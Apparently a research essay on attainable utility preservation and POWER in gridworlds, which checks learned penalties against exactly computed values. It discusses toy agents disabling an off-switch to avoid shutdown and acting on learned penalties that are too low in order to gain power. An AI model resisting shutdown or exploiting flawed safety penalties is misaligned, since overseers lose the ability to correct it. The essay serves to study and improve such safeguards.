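# Comparing learned and exact attainable-utility power in gridworlds and small Markov decision processes

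## What is attainable-utility power, and why compare a learned value with an exact one?

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method in AI safety research for limiting the side effects of artificial agents. The agent pursues its task but is penalized whenever an action changes how well it could pursue a set of other goals that nobody has asked it to pursue. An agent that could do well at many different goals is powerful in one ordinary sense of the word, so AUP in effect penalizes gaining or losing power. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed the method in *Conservative Agency* and tested it in gridworlds, toy environments in which an agent moves between the squares of a small board.

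To compute the penalty, the agent needs to know the best result it could get on each of those other goals from its current state. It usually has to learn these values by trial and error, and the learned values contain mistakes. The mistakes matter more than they would if the values were only reported, because the agent picks its actions partly to keep the penalty low and so tends to favor actions whose penalty is mistakenly low. In a small enough environment, a computer can calculate the true values, which makes it possible to check how wrong the learned ones are in the states the agent visits.

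### The Markov decision process

Researchers usually describe an agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts. The first is a set of states. In a gridworld, a state is a full description of the board, including the positions of the agent, the crate and anything else that can move. The second is a set of actions, such as a step up, down, left or right. The third is a transition function $T$, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The fourth is a reward function $R$, which assigns a number to each action in each state. The fifth is a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, which reduces later rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$. At $\gamma = 0.996$, the default that Turner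 and colleagues use, a reward of 1 a hundred steps away counts as about 0.67 now, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma) = 250$.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow. The optimal value $V^*_R(s)$ is the highest expected return that any policy can get from state $s$ under reward function $R$. The Q-function $Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the same thing with the first move fixed: the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible for $R$ from then on. These values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, here in the form that *Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Population Processes* (2024) gives:

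$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

The optimal value of an action, $Q^*$, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. An agent that always takes the action with the highest $Q^*$ acts optimally.

Anyone who knows $T$ and $R$ can solve the equation for these numbers directly, for example by value iteration, which applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the numbers stop changing. An agent that does not know $T$ can estimate them from experience, usually by Q-learning in a gridworld. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each action in each state. After taking action $a$ in state $s$ and reaching $s'$, it moves the entry for $(s,a)$ some way towards $R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. If the agent has never tried an action in a state, that entry keeps its starting value, usually zero, whatever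 the action would lead to.

Attainable utility is another name for optimal value, the highest expected discounted return the agent could get for a given reward function, from a given state or after a given action. It depends on the environment and the goal, not on what the agent will actually do. For example, a robot built to fetch coffee has an attainable utility for flooding the kitchen, even if it will never do so.

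### The AUP penalty

People who write reward functions make mistakes and want to be able to fix them. Turner and colleagues describe this as a game in rounds, in which the designers supply a reward function, the agent optimises it, and the designers correct it. Some damage affects all later rounds. If a factory robot with a badly written reward function breaks an expensive machine, a better reward function will not repair the machine. The broken machine also gets in the way of nearly every goal that involves the factory, including the correct goal that nobody has written down yet. An agent that keeps its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will therefore often keep its ability to pursue the correct one.

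The designer supplies a finite set of auxiliary rewards $R_1, \dots, R_n$, reward functions that serve only to measure what the agent could achieve. They can be random. The environment also needs a no-op, written $\varnothing$, the action of doing nothing. The AUP penalty for action $a$ in state $s$ is then

$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

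For each auxiliary reward, the formula takes the difference between what the agent could attain after the action and what it could attain after doing nothing for one step. It then adds up these differences, so the total for doing nothing is always zero.

The raw sum depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, which are arbitrary. For non-negative auxiliary rewards, one choice that Turner and colleagues offer is to divide by the agent's total attainable utility after the no-op:

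$$\text{SCALE}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing), \qquad R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{PENALTY}(s,a)}{\text{SCALE}(s)}$$

The ratio is the scaled penalty, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it weighs against the task reward $R$. A scaled penalty of 0.1 means that the changes add up to a tenth of everything the agent could attain by standing still. Doubling all the auxiliary rewards doubles both sums, so the ratio stays the same. In an environment that runs forever, adding a positive constant to the auxiliary rewards makes every scaled penalty smaller, because the constant cancels in the differences but increases SCALE. Any comparison between learned and exact penalties therefore has to use the same auxiliary rewards, including any added constant.

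The penalty for finishing a task illustrates the size of $\lambda$. In most of the 2019 gridworlds, the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, and after that it can attain nothing on any auxiliary reward. PENALTY then equals SCALE, so their ratio is 1 and the agent receives $1 - \lambda$ for a goal worth 1. With the default $\lambda = 0.67$ it receives 0.33, and above $\lambda = 1$ it never reaches the goal.

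The penalty uses an absolute value so that it counts increases in what the agent can attain as well as decreases. Becoming better at the correct goal is unobjectionable, but an agent can also increase what it can attain by avoiding shutdown. Suppose that doing nothing would lead to shutdown. An agent that disables the off-switch can attain more on almost every auxiliary reward than one that lets itself be shut down, so a penalty on decreases alone would let it disable the switch without penalty. The decrease-only variant in the 2019 experiments disabled the switch. With the absolute difference, escaping correction is a large change and receives a large penalty.

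Even so, the one-step formula penalizes an agent too little for disabling its off-switch. The term $Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$ assumes that the agent does nothing for one step and then follows the best policy for $R_i$, which may well mean disabling the switch on the next step. In Turner and colleagues' worked example, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at their default discount. They address this by comparing longer periods of inaction. Computing the one-step penalty exactly would not fix the problem, which comes from the formula rather than from learning. An exact value shows what the formula penalizes, but not whether it penalizes the right things.

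### POWER

The AUP penalty measures changes in power without ever assigning a state an amount of power. A later line of work supplies that amount. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. The natural first attempt is to take a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over reward functions and average the optimal value of a state over it. This has two defects. It includes the reward for the state the agent already occupies, over which the agent has no control, and it tends to grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Subtracting that first reward and rescaling fixes both:

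$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

(Here rewards belong to states alone, so $R$ takes one argument.)

Take a hall with $k$ exits. Each exit leads in one step to its own absorbing state, a state that the agent can never leave, and each absorbing state has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Call these rewards $r_1, \dots, r_k$. The best policy goes straight to the highest one and collects it forever, so

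$$V^*_R(s) - R(s) = (\gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots)\max_i r_i = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\max_i r_i$$

The factor in front of the definition cancels the fraction, and POWER is simply the expected maximum of $k$ uniform draws. All $k$ draws fall below $x$ with probability $x^k$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i r_i\big] = \int_0^1 (1 - x^k)\,dx = \frac{k}{k+1}$$

One exit gives a POWER of 1/2, two give 2/3, three give 3/4 and nine give 9/10, so each further exit adds less than the one before. The discount factor does not affect these values because every exit is one step away and permanent, a special feature of this layout. Turner and colleagues also calculate POWER for a state where the agent can either stay put or move back and forth to a neighbour, collecting the neighbour's reward only every other step. The result is $\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\left(\frac{2}{3} + \frac{\gamma}{2}\right)$, which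 falls from 2/3 towards 7/12 as $\gamma$ rises from 0 to 1.

If the hall now has three exits and a Q-learner explores it without ever taking the third, its table entries for that exit stay at zero under every reward function. Its estimate of POWER is then the expected maximum of two draws, 2/3, while the true POWER is 3/4. The error of 1/12 comes entirely from the one-third of reward functions for which the third exit is best. For those, the learned value of the hall is too low by 1/4 on average (in the same rescaled units), and for the rest it is exactly right. With five random auxiliary rewards, there is about a 13% chance that none favours the third exit, so a small auxiliary set can miss the error altogether.

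POWER also depends on the distribution over reward functions. If all the reward sits on a dead end, the dead end has maximal POWER, as Turner and colleagues point out. Turner has since become sceptical of the theory's relevance to real systems. In a May 2023 note at the top of his post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, he says its narrow technical claims are correct but calls it "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it paints an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. That is a serious objection to using POWER to predict what trained agents will want, but it seems to me less damaging to POWER as a measure, which needs only a definite environment and set of reward functions.

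The AUP penalty and POWER connect through an inequality. With many random auxiliary rewards, the average penalty per auxiliary reward approaches the expected absolute change in attainable utility. An average of absolute values is never smaller than the absolute value of the average. Suppose that the action leads to state $s_a$ and the no-op to state $s_\varnothing$, and that every state has the same mean reward. Then

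$$\mathbb{E}_{R}\big|Q_R(s,a) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)\big| \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}\,\big|\text{POWER}(s_a) - \text{POWER}(s_\varnothing)\big|$$

So an action that changes POWER a lot, in either direction, always carries a large expected penalty. The forum post *Attainable Utility Preservation* uses a bound of this kind to argue that changes in power mainly drive the penalty. But a large expected penalty does not imply a large change in POWER. If the action leads to one dead end and the no-op to another, both have a POWER of 1/2, yet their rewards differ by 1/3 on average and the agent is penalized for the difference. AUP therefore penalizes replacing one set of prospects with another, as well as changes in power.

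### Why the errors at chosen actions count most

The missed exit becomes a problem once a penalty depends on it. Picture an agent on a moving walkway that is about to enter a hall. If it does nothing, it arrives in a hall with two open exits. If it presses a button on the way, it arrives in the same hall with a third exit unlocked. Let the auxiliary rewards be uniform random numbers on the exits and zero everywhere else. With many auxiliary rewards, the exact scaled penalty for the button approaches

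$$\frac{3/4 - 2/3}{2/3} = \frac{1}{8}$$

A learner that has never gone through the third exit computes 2/3 with or without the button, and charges nothing for pressing it.

The value error is the learned attainable utility minus the exact one. The penalty gap is the learned scaled penalty minus the exact scaled penalty for one action in one state, so a negative gap means that the agent is penalized too little. For the button, the penalty gap is −1/8. After multiplying by $\lambda = 0.67$, the exact penalty would be about 0.084. Suppose the button brings 0.05 of extra task reward and nothing else differs. An agent that faces the exact penalty leaves the third exit locked, but an agent that faces the learned penalty, which is zero because of a modest error in one part of the table, opens the exit and gains power.

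An average over the whole table could easily hide this. If the table has a hundred entries and only the button's is wrong, the average penalty gap is −0.00125, so the table looks very accurate. But the agent presses the button every time it rides the walkway, and it never encounters most of the other entries.

Choosing the action with the smallest learned penalty tends to make the agent's penalty too low, even when the learned penalties are unbiased. Suppose that ten actions bring the same task reward and have the same exact scaled penalty of 0.4, and that each learned penalty has an independent error drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1. The errors average zero, but the agent takes the action with the smallest learned penalty, and the expected error of the smallest of ten such draws is $-0.1 + 0.2/11$, or about −0.08. (This follows by symmetry from the $k/(k+1)$ calculation.) The agent's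 penalty is therefore about 0.32 on average, roughly a fifth less than it should be.

Optimising a learned estimate has gone wrong in practice. Turner and colleagues cite an agent that exploited a learned reward predictor in the video game Pong by volleying the ball indefinitely. The example shows that such exploitation can happen, but because the predictor represented the task itself, it doesn't show how often the same problem would affect a penalty on power.

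Turner and colleagues prove that Q-learning on the penalised reward converges with probability 1, even though the agent is still learning the values used to compute its penalties. The proof assumes unlimited exploration and suitably shrinking learning rates, and in that limit every gap between the learned and exact penalties vanishes. Training runs stop much earlier, after 6,000 episodes in the 2019 experiments. For a finite run, a step in the proof gives only a worst-case bound. If every auxiliary value is within $\delta$ of its exact value, the unscaled penalty is within $2n\delta$ of its own, where $n$ is the number of auxiliary rewards. With their default of thirty, that is $60\delta$. The bound is the same for all states, so it doesn't show whether the errors are on the agent's path or in states it never visits. Continued learning may correct some errors on the path, where the agent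 gathers most of its experience, but it corrects the button's entry only if the agent later tries the third exit.

The accuracy of such measurements matters more in designs that give the penalty strict priority. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts AUP to use the agent's beliefs about the state and ranks that penalty above the task, so the agent maximises task utility only among the options that do best on the safety terms. In AUP, a small difference in penalty between two options changes the decision only when their task rewards are close. If an agent had to estimate the penalty under strict priority, a tiny error could make it give up any amount of task reward.

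In large environments, researchers can't check learned values against exact ones. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied AUP to large random worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, using a single random auxiliary reward, and their agent completed its task while avoiding many side effects. This is good evidence about the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the penalties were accurate. A single level probably has millions of states, according to the estimate in *Attainable Utility Preservation*, so nobody can tabulate the exact values. The off-switch gridworld has about 19 states with five actions in each, so a table of the exact values for an auxiliary reward has fewer than a hundred entries. A researcher can compare each entry with the learned value along the agent's route.

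## How is exact attainable utility computed, and in how large an environment?

Computing attainable utility exactly requires a complete list of the states and where each action leads from each state. In a gridworld, a short program can build that list. It starts from the opening board, tries every action from each board it finds, adds any new boards to the list, and stops when no new ones appear. Value iteration then computes the values from the list, without an agent having to explore. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) used exact solvers as the ground truth for learned Q-functions in eight small domains, though for task rewards rather than auxiliary ones.

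### Value iteration, one auxiliary reward at a time

For an auxiliary reward $R_i$, the procedure is:

1. Set $Q^{(0)}(s,a) = 0$ for every state and action.
2. Compute every entry again from the old table:
$$Q^{(k+1)}(s,a) = R_i(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^{(k)}(s',a')\Big]$$
3. Repeat step 2 until the remaining error is small enough. Each repetition is a sweep.
4. Store the table and start again with the next auxiliary reward.

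After $k$ sweeps, each entry is the best expected return over $k$ steps. If the agent can collect a reward of 1 at every step, the entry at $\gamma = 0.996$ is 1 after one sweep, 1.996 after two and 2.988 after three, and it slowly approaches 250.

The error shrinks at a known rate. Suppose that no entry in the table is wrong by more than $e$. Then the best entry in any next state is also wrong by at most $e$, and so is an average over next states. The discount multiplies this by $\gamma$, so after one more sweep no entry is wrong by more than $\gamma e$. Mathematicians call such an operation a contraction. With rewards between 0 and 1, no value exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$, so a table of zeros is wrong by at most that much. Jamieson, in slides for a University of Washington course on reinforcement learning, derives the resulting bound:

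$$\max_{s,a}\big|Q^{(k)}(s,a) - Q^*(s,a)\big| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.996$ the bound starts at 250. Bringing it down to 0.01 requires $\gamma^k \le 0.00004$, which takes about 2,530 sweeps.

Programs often stop earlier, once a sweep changes no entry by more than some tolerance $d$. This is risky when $\gamma$ is close to 1, because the remaining error can be as large as $\gamma d/(1-\gamma)$, or $249d$ here. With a tolerance of 0.01, the value error can be as large as 2.49, which corresponds to a POWER error of 0.01. That is large compared with the differences that matter. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$, or 0.004, for rewards between 0 and 1. Neighbouring entries tend to be too low by similar amounts, so much of the error would probably cancel in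 a penalty, but this isn't guaranteed.

An error of 0.01 in the values is harmless by comparison. The entries start at zero and the rewards are non-negative, so the entries approach their exact values from below. Each difference in attainable utility is therefore off by at most 0.01, and a sum over thirty auxiliary rewards is off by at most 0.3. SCALE, the sum that divides the penalty, is normally in the thousands.

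Policy iteration is the main alternative. It starts from any policy, computes what that policy is worth, switches to the action with the highest value in each state, and repeats. A fixed policy $\pi$ involves no choice of best action, so the Bellman equation becomes a system of linear equations with the solution

$$V^\pi = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R_\pi$$

where $P_\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under $\pi$ and $R_\pi$ lists its rewards. Because the policies are finite in number and no round makes the values worse, the method ends at an exactly optimal policy, apart from rounding. Jamieson puts the cost of a round at the order of $|S|^3$ operations, where $|S|$ is the number of states. That's a billion for 1,000 states. For 110,000 states, the full matrix alone would have 12 billion entries and take up about 96 gigabytes, so a program would need to exploit the fact that nearly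 all of them are zero.

### Where it stops being practical

With 1,000 states, 5 actions, 30 auxiliary rewards and 2,530 sweeps, value iteration makes about $4 \times 10^8$ updates. This count assumes deterministic moves, with the single next state stored for each action. If the program instead receives a full row of probabilities for each action, it must scan all 1,000 entries at every update. RL Theory's *Value Iteration and Our First Lower Bound* gives the number of operations in such a sweep as on the order of $|S|^2|A|$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, and proves that any planning method with this kind of input needs at least that much work in the worst case.

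The number of states is the main constraint on exact computation. On a board with 30 free cells, an agent and one crate have at most $30 \times 29 = 870$ arrangements. With $m$ identical crates, the maximum is $30 \times \binom{29}{m}$. The times below assume a hundred million updates per second, a modest rate for compiled code.

| Identical crates | States, at most | Updates for 30 auxiliary rewards | Time |
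|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 870 | $3.3 \times 10^8$ | 3 seconds |
| 2 | 12,180 | $4.6 \times 10^9$ | 46 seconds |
| 3 | 109,620 | $4.2 \times 10^{10}$ | 7 minutes |
| 5 | 3,562,650 | $1.4 \times 10^{12}$ | 4 hours |

These counts are upper limits, because walls and corners make some arrangements unreachable. The number of states still grows steeply, and it grows faster when each cell can vary independently. Thirty cells that can each be alive or dead, as in the Game of Life worlds that Turner and colleagues used, have about a billion configurations, not counting the agent's position.

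Some related measures become intractable in smaller environments than attainable utility does. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) penalise an agent for making states harder to reach, and they write that the exact form of their measure is not tractable beyond gridworlds. It needs a value for every pair of states, which is 12 billion values on the three-crate board, compared with 3.3 million for attainable utility with thirty auxiliary rewards.

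With enough engineering, tables can get much larger. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, tabulated 155 deterministic environments from common benchmarks, including 67 Atari games and 33 gridworlds, some with over 100 million states. They had to shorten some of the games to keep the tables manageable, and no horizon is longer than 200 steps. For attainable utility at $\gamma = 0.996$, a 200-step limit would cut off about 45% of the value of a steady reward.

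### Exact values for the wrong problem

An exact solver is useful for the comparison only if it solves the same problem the learner faced. The easiest mistake is to mishandle the time limit. In the 2019 gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, an episode ends after 20 steps, and the agent doesn't observe the time. A reward of 1 at every step has a discounted value of 250 if the world continues forever but only 19.3 if it stops after 20 steps. The scaled penalty also changes, because reaching a permanent source of reward one step late reduces its value by 0.4% in the endless world and about 5% in the 20-step one.

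A learner that can't observe its time limit may match neither. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained a Q-learner on a small grid with goals worth 50 and 20, a penalty of 1 per move and a hidden limit of 3 steps. Two moves from the larger goal, the exact value is 47.5 with two or three steps left, and zero with one step left, when the best choice is to stay put. Their formula for the learner gives 31.3, an average over situations that it can't tell apart. This average also depends on the agent's behaviour. If the agent stays in its starting cell for a whole episode of $T$ steps, a given step there ends the episode with probability $1/T$, but if it always leaves at once, the episode never ends there. So there is no single exact value, independent of how the agent explores, against which to check such a learner.

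The experimenter therefore has to decide whether the time limit is part of the environment or only a way to restart training. If it is part of the environment, the state should include the remaining time. This multiplies the one-crate table by 20, to 17,400 states, but solving it takes less computation because the solver can start at the last step and work backwards, reaching the exact answer in 20 passes over the 870 boards. If the limit only restarts training, the learner should treat the cut-off as an ordinary move and add the discounted value of the state where it stopped. Its results should then be compared with the exact solution to the endless problem. *Learning to Locomote* (2020), a study of simulated walking tasks, notes that researchers often leave this choice undocumented, although it affects the final policy. Turner and colleagues' printed update rule has no separate case for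 the cut-off, so anyone repeating their experiments would have to check the code.

Genuine terminal states also need a value, and attainable utility can be computed exactly under either of two conventions. Turner and colleagues set it to zero once the agent reaches the goal. The theory of POWER instead has the agent stay in the terminal state and keep collecting that state's reward. With nineteen reachable cells and uniform random rewards, and ignoring walking time, the agent could then attain about 0.95 per step by not finishing and 0.5 by finishing. The scaled penalty for finishing would be about 0.47 under this second convention, compared with 1 under the first. At $\lambda = 0.67$, the agent would receive 0.68 for reaching the goal instead of 0.33.

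Countdowns raise the same issue on a smaller scale. In the off-switch gridworld, the agent is shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and a yellow indicator appears one step before shutdown. A table indexed only by the agent's position would treat boards with and without the indicator as the same state, so the state has to include the indicator.

The discount factor must also match. Krakovna and colleagues use 0.99, at which a steady reward of 1 is worth 100 rather than 250. They leave out the undiscounted version of attainable utility because of convergence problems. At $\gamma = 1$, the sweeps no longer shrink the error, and the values can grow without limit.

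Finally, the solver must use the same comparison with inaction as the learner. Instead of stopping after one step, the planning agents in the 2019 experiments follow both the action and the no-op with further no-ops until step 9 and compare attainable utilities there. Krakovna and colleagues object that a single later comparison misses anything that happens afterwards, so they average over the whole period of inaction. If $I^k(s)$ is the state after $k$ no-ops, their rollout value is

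$$RV(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,V\big(I^k(s)\big)$$

All of these penalties are easy to compute from an exact table when moves are deterministic. But they differ, as the off-switch example showed, so a researcher who compared a learned one-step penalty with an exact nine-step one would mistake the difference between the formulas for learning error.

### POWER has a sampling error

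An AUP penalty with a fixed auxiliary set has no sampling error. Once the thirty auxiliary rewards are chosen, even at random, solving the environment for each one gives the penalty. POWER averages over a whole distribution of reward functions, so unless the layout is simple enough for a formula, a researcher has to draw reward functions, solve the environment for each, and average the results. With $n$ independent draws, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the result across reward functions.

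In the hall with three exits, POWER is 3/4 and $\sigma$ is about 0.19, so 30 draws give a standard error of 0.035. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 375 draws, and reducing it to 0.001 takes 37,500. In an environment with 1,000 states, 37,500 draws require about $5 \times 10^{11}$ updates, or an hour and twenty minutes at the speed assumed above.

Comparing two states takes fewer draws if both are evaluated on the same randomly drawn reward functions. The true difference in POWER between a hall with three exits and one with two is 0.083. With thirty separate draws for each hall, the standard error of the estimated difference is 0.056, so the result could easily be noise. With thirty shared draws it is 0.030, because a draw that raises one estimate usually raises the other. For the same reason, a comparison of learned with exact POWER should use the same reward functions for both.

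### Checking the solver

Errors in the supposedly exact values would look like errors in the learner, so the solver needs its own tests. A simple test is to run value iteration and policy iteration on the same environment and confirm that they agree to within the error bound. A second calculation can also catch mistakes in published formulas. For the rollout value above, Krakovna and colleagues print the recursion $RV(s) = (1-\gamma)\big(V(s) + \gamma\,RV(I(s))\big)$, which doesn't match their sum. The correct right-hand side is $(1-\gamma)V(s) + \gamma\,RV(I(s))$. If $V$ stays constant during inaction, the sum equals $V$, but the printed recursion gives about $V/100$ at $\gamma = 0.99$.

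Small cases with known answers can help catch errors that comparing two solvers would miss, such as a mistake in a list of states that both use. For uniform random rewards, Turner and colleagues give formulas for the average optimal value of several kinds of state. At $\gamma = 0.996$, the averages are 125 for a dead end, 145.8 for a state where the agent can stay or alternate with a neighbour, and 166.5 if it can also settle at the neighbour permanently. A solver run on many random rewards should reproduce these values within its standard error. Its output can also be compared with that of POWERplay, Gladstone AI's open-source toolkit for studying power-seeking in reinforcement learning agents, which comes with examples of normal results.

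Another quick test is to rescale or shift the auxiliary rewards. Doubling them should leave every scaled penalty unchanged. Adding a constant $b$ should raise every attainable utility by $b/(1-\gamma)$ and leave the unscaled penalty unchanged, as Turner and colleagues prove. With $b = 0.1$, each value should rise by 25. But their proof relies on rewards that continue forever. If ended episodes are worth zero, the value of the ended state stays at zero while the other values rise, so the unscaled penalty for finishing should increase. If it doesn't, the program is probably still counting rewards after the episode has ended.

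## In which direction do learned penalties err?

A learned penalty can be too high or too low. If it is too high, the agent avoids harmless actions and may leave its task unfinished. If it is too low, the agent may gain or destroy options when an accurate penalty would have deterred it. Underestimating what the agent can attain makes the penalty too low only in some cases, because the AUP penalty depends on the difference between two learned values.

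### The gap for one auxiliary reward

Take one auxiliary reward, one state $s$ and one action $a$. Let $D = Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,\varnothing)$ be the exact change in attainable utility, and let $\delta$ be the value error for the action minus the value error for the no-op. The learned change is then $D + \delta$, and the error in the unscaled penalty is

$$|D + \delta| - |D|$$

If both values are wrong by the same amount, $\delta$ is zero and the unscaled penalty is correct, even if every entry in the table is 50 too low.

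Otherwise, the penalty is too low only when $|D+\delta| < |D|$. Squaring both sides gives $\delta(2D + \delta) < 0$, so $\delta$ must have the opposite sign to $D$ and be smaller than $2|D|$ in size. Suppose an action raises attainable utility by 10. If $\delta = -4$, the learned change is 6 and the penalty is 4 too low. If $\delta = -10$, the penalty is zero. If $\delta = -25$, the learned change is $-15$, so the gain looks like a loss and the penalty is 5 too high. The penalty cannot fall below zero, so it can be too low by at most $|D|$, but it can be too high by as much as $|\delta|$.

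Random errors that average zero never lower the average penalty, because the absolute value is convex. The table shows the effect when $\delta$ is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$.

| Exact change $D$ | Average error in the penalty | Chance that the penalty is too low |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.80σ | 0% |
| 0.5σ | +0.40σ | 34% |
| σ | +0.17σ | 48% |
| 2σ | +0.02σ | 50% |
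| 3σ | +0.001σ | 50% |

Noise thus increases the average penalty for harmless actions. Suppose that the exact values are 125, the average for a dead end at $\gamma = 0.996$, and that each learned value has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5. Then $\sigma$ is about 7.1, and a harmless action has an average unscaled penalty of 5.6 per auxiliary reward, or 0.045 after scaling. At $\lambda = 0.67$ this reduces the agent's reward by 0.03 per step, so eleven harmless steps cancel the 0.33 it receives for reaching the goal. Adding more auxiliary rewards makes the penalty more predictable but doesn't reduce its average.

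For large changes in attainable utility, noise hardly affects the penalty averaged over many learned tables. But the agent acts on a single table, which for any one auxiliary reward is about as likely to make the penalty too low as too high.

### Errors in SCALE

The scaled penalty also divides by SCALE, which the agent has to learn too. If the learned changes are right but the learned SCALE is 25% too high, every scaled penalty in that state is 20% too low. For one auxiliary reward, the scaled penalty is too low exactly when

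$$\frac{|D+\delta|}{|D|} < \frac{\text{learned SCALE}}{\text{exact SCALE}}$$

An error that multiplies all values by the same factor therefore doesn't affect the scaled penalties. If an error instead adds the same amount to all values, it cancels in the differences but still changes the value they are divided by. In the table whose entries are all 50 too low, an exact value of 125 appears as 75, so the scaled penalties are 67% too high.

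The direction of the error would be easier to predict if the penalty were proportional to the agent's level of power. Underestimating power would then always make the penalty too low, and no error would cancel. Findings that an algorithm over- or underestimates values apply directly to such a penalty, but for AUP they don't determine the direction of the error unless one also knows how the errors differ between the action and the no-op.

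### Tables that start at zero

In one common setting, Q-learning never overestimates a value: the table starts at zero, rewards are never negative, and every action in a state always leads to the same next state.

The proof is by induction. At the start the claim holds, because every entry is zero and no exact value is negative. Suppose that it holds before an update of the entry for $(s,a)$. The update moves the entry towards a target, and since no entry for the next state $s'$ is too high,

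$$R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \;\le\; R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \;=\; Q^*(s,a)$$

With a learning rate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the new entry is a weighted average of the old entry and this target. Neither exceeds $Q^*(s,a)$, so the average doesn't either. This holds for any order of updates and any amount of exploration.

Turner and colleagues' setup meets most of these conditions, with auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1 and $\alpha = 1$. Whether the bound holds in a rerun depends on the starting values in the code and on whether the recorded state determines the next one. If outcomes are random, the bound can fail after a single update. For example, if an action gives a reward of 10 or 0 with equal probability, its exact value is 5, but with $\alpha = 1$ the learned value is 10 after a try that gives 10.

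When every value error is zero or negative, the sign of $\delta$ depends on which of the two values is further below its true value. The table gives the direction of the unscaled error.

| Larger underestimate | The action increases attainable utility | The action decreases attainable utility |
|---|---|---|
| After the action | Too low, unless $\delta$ exceeds twice the gain in size | Too high |
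| After the no-op | Too high | Too low, unless $\delta$ exceeds twice the loss in size |

Learned penalties tend to be too low for unexplored gains in power and too high for unexplored losses. The button that unlocks an unexplored third exit gives the agent a gain that the table doesn't record, so the penalty for pressing it is too low. If an action drops the agent into a cellar that has few ways out and that it has hardly explored, the learned value there is even lower than the true one, so the penalty for the drop is too high.

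But the second half of that rule covers only losses whose aftermath is unexplored. If the agent wedges a crate against a door it has never opened, it loses an unexplored option that doing nothing would have preserved, and the penalty for that loss is too low. This case may be less common, since doing nothing usually leaves the agent in familiar surroundings, but it is the kind of side effect that AUP should prevent.

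An action the agent has never tried has an entry of zero for every auxiliary reward. Its learned penalty therefore equals the learned SCALE, and its scaled penalty is 1, as high as for ending the episode. This protection disappears quickly, after a single try if $\alpha = 1$. That try replaces the zero with the value of the options already learned in the next state, and the penalty then leaves out any options there that the agent has not discovered. If the no-op is untried, SCALE is zero and the formula is undefined, so the program needs a rule for that case.

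### Slow learning at high discount factors

Starting the Q-table at zero matters more when $\gamma$ is close to 1, because the exact values are then further from zero. If an agent can collect a reward of 1 at every step by staying put, the entry for staying needs about 1,150 updates at $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.996$ to come within 1% of its exact value.

Training for 6,000 episodes of at most 20 steps gives at most 120,000 updates per auxiliary reward. On a one-crate board with 870 arrangements and five actions, that is an average of at most 28 updates per table entry. Twenty-eight full sweeps of value iteration would reach only 11% of the value of a steady reward. Q-learning updates entries unevenly and uses each new value immediately in later updates, so the true figure could be quite different, but there is no reason to assume that the values have finished rising.

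An unfinished table that covers only the next 28 steps makes some scaled penalties too high and others too low. In such a table, reaching a permanent source of reward one step sooner changes attainable utility by about 3.9% instead of 0.4%, so the penalty for an ordinary step can be ten times too high. If an action opens a route to a source 40 steps away, the table omits the gain, so the penalty is zero.

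The results of Turner and colleagues are consistent with this account. Low discount factors, which also shorten the horizon, led to a substantial penalty whenever their agent moved. In the crate gridworld, performance was best near $\gamma = 0.996$ and fell as $\gamma$ approached 1. They attributed the fall to the increasing experience needed to learn the auxiliary values, but they scored only the agent's behaviour, so the fall doesn't show which penalties were wrong or in which direction.

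### Noise and the maximum

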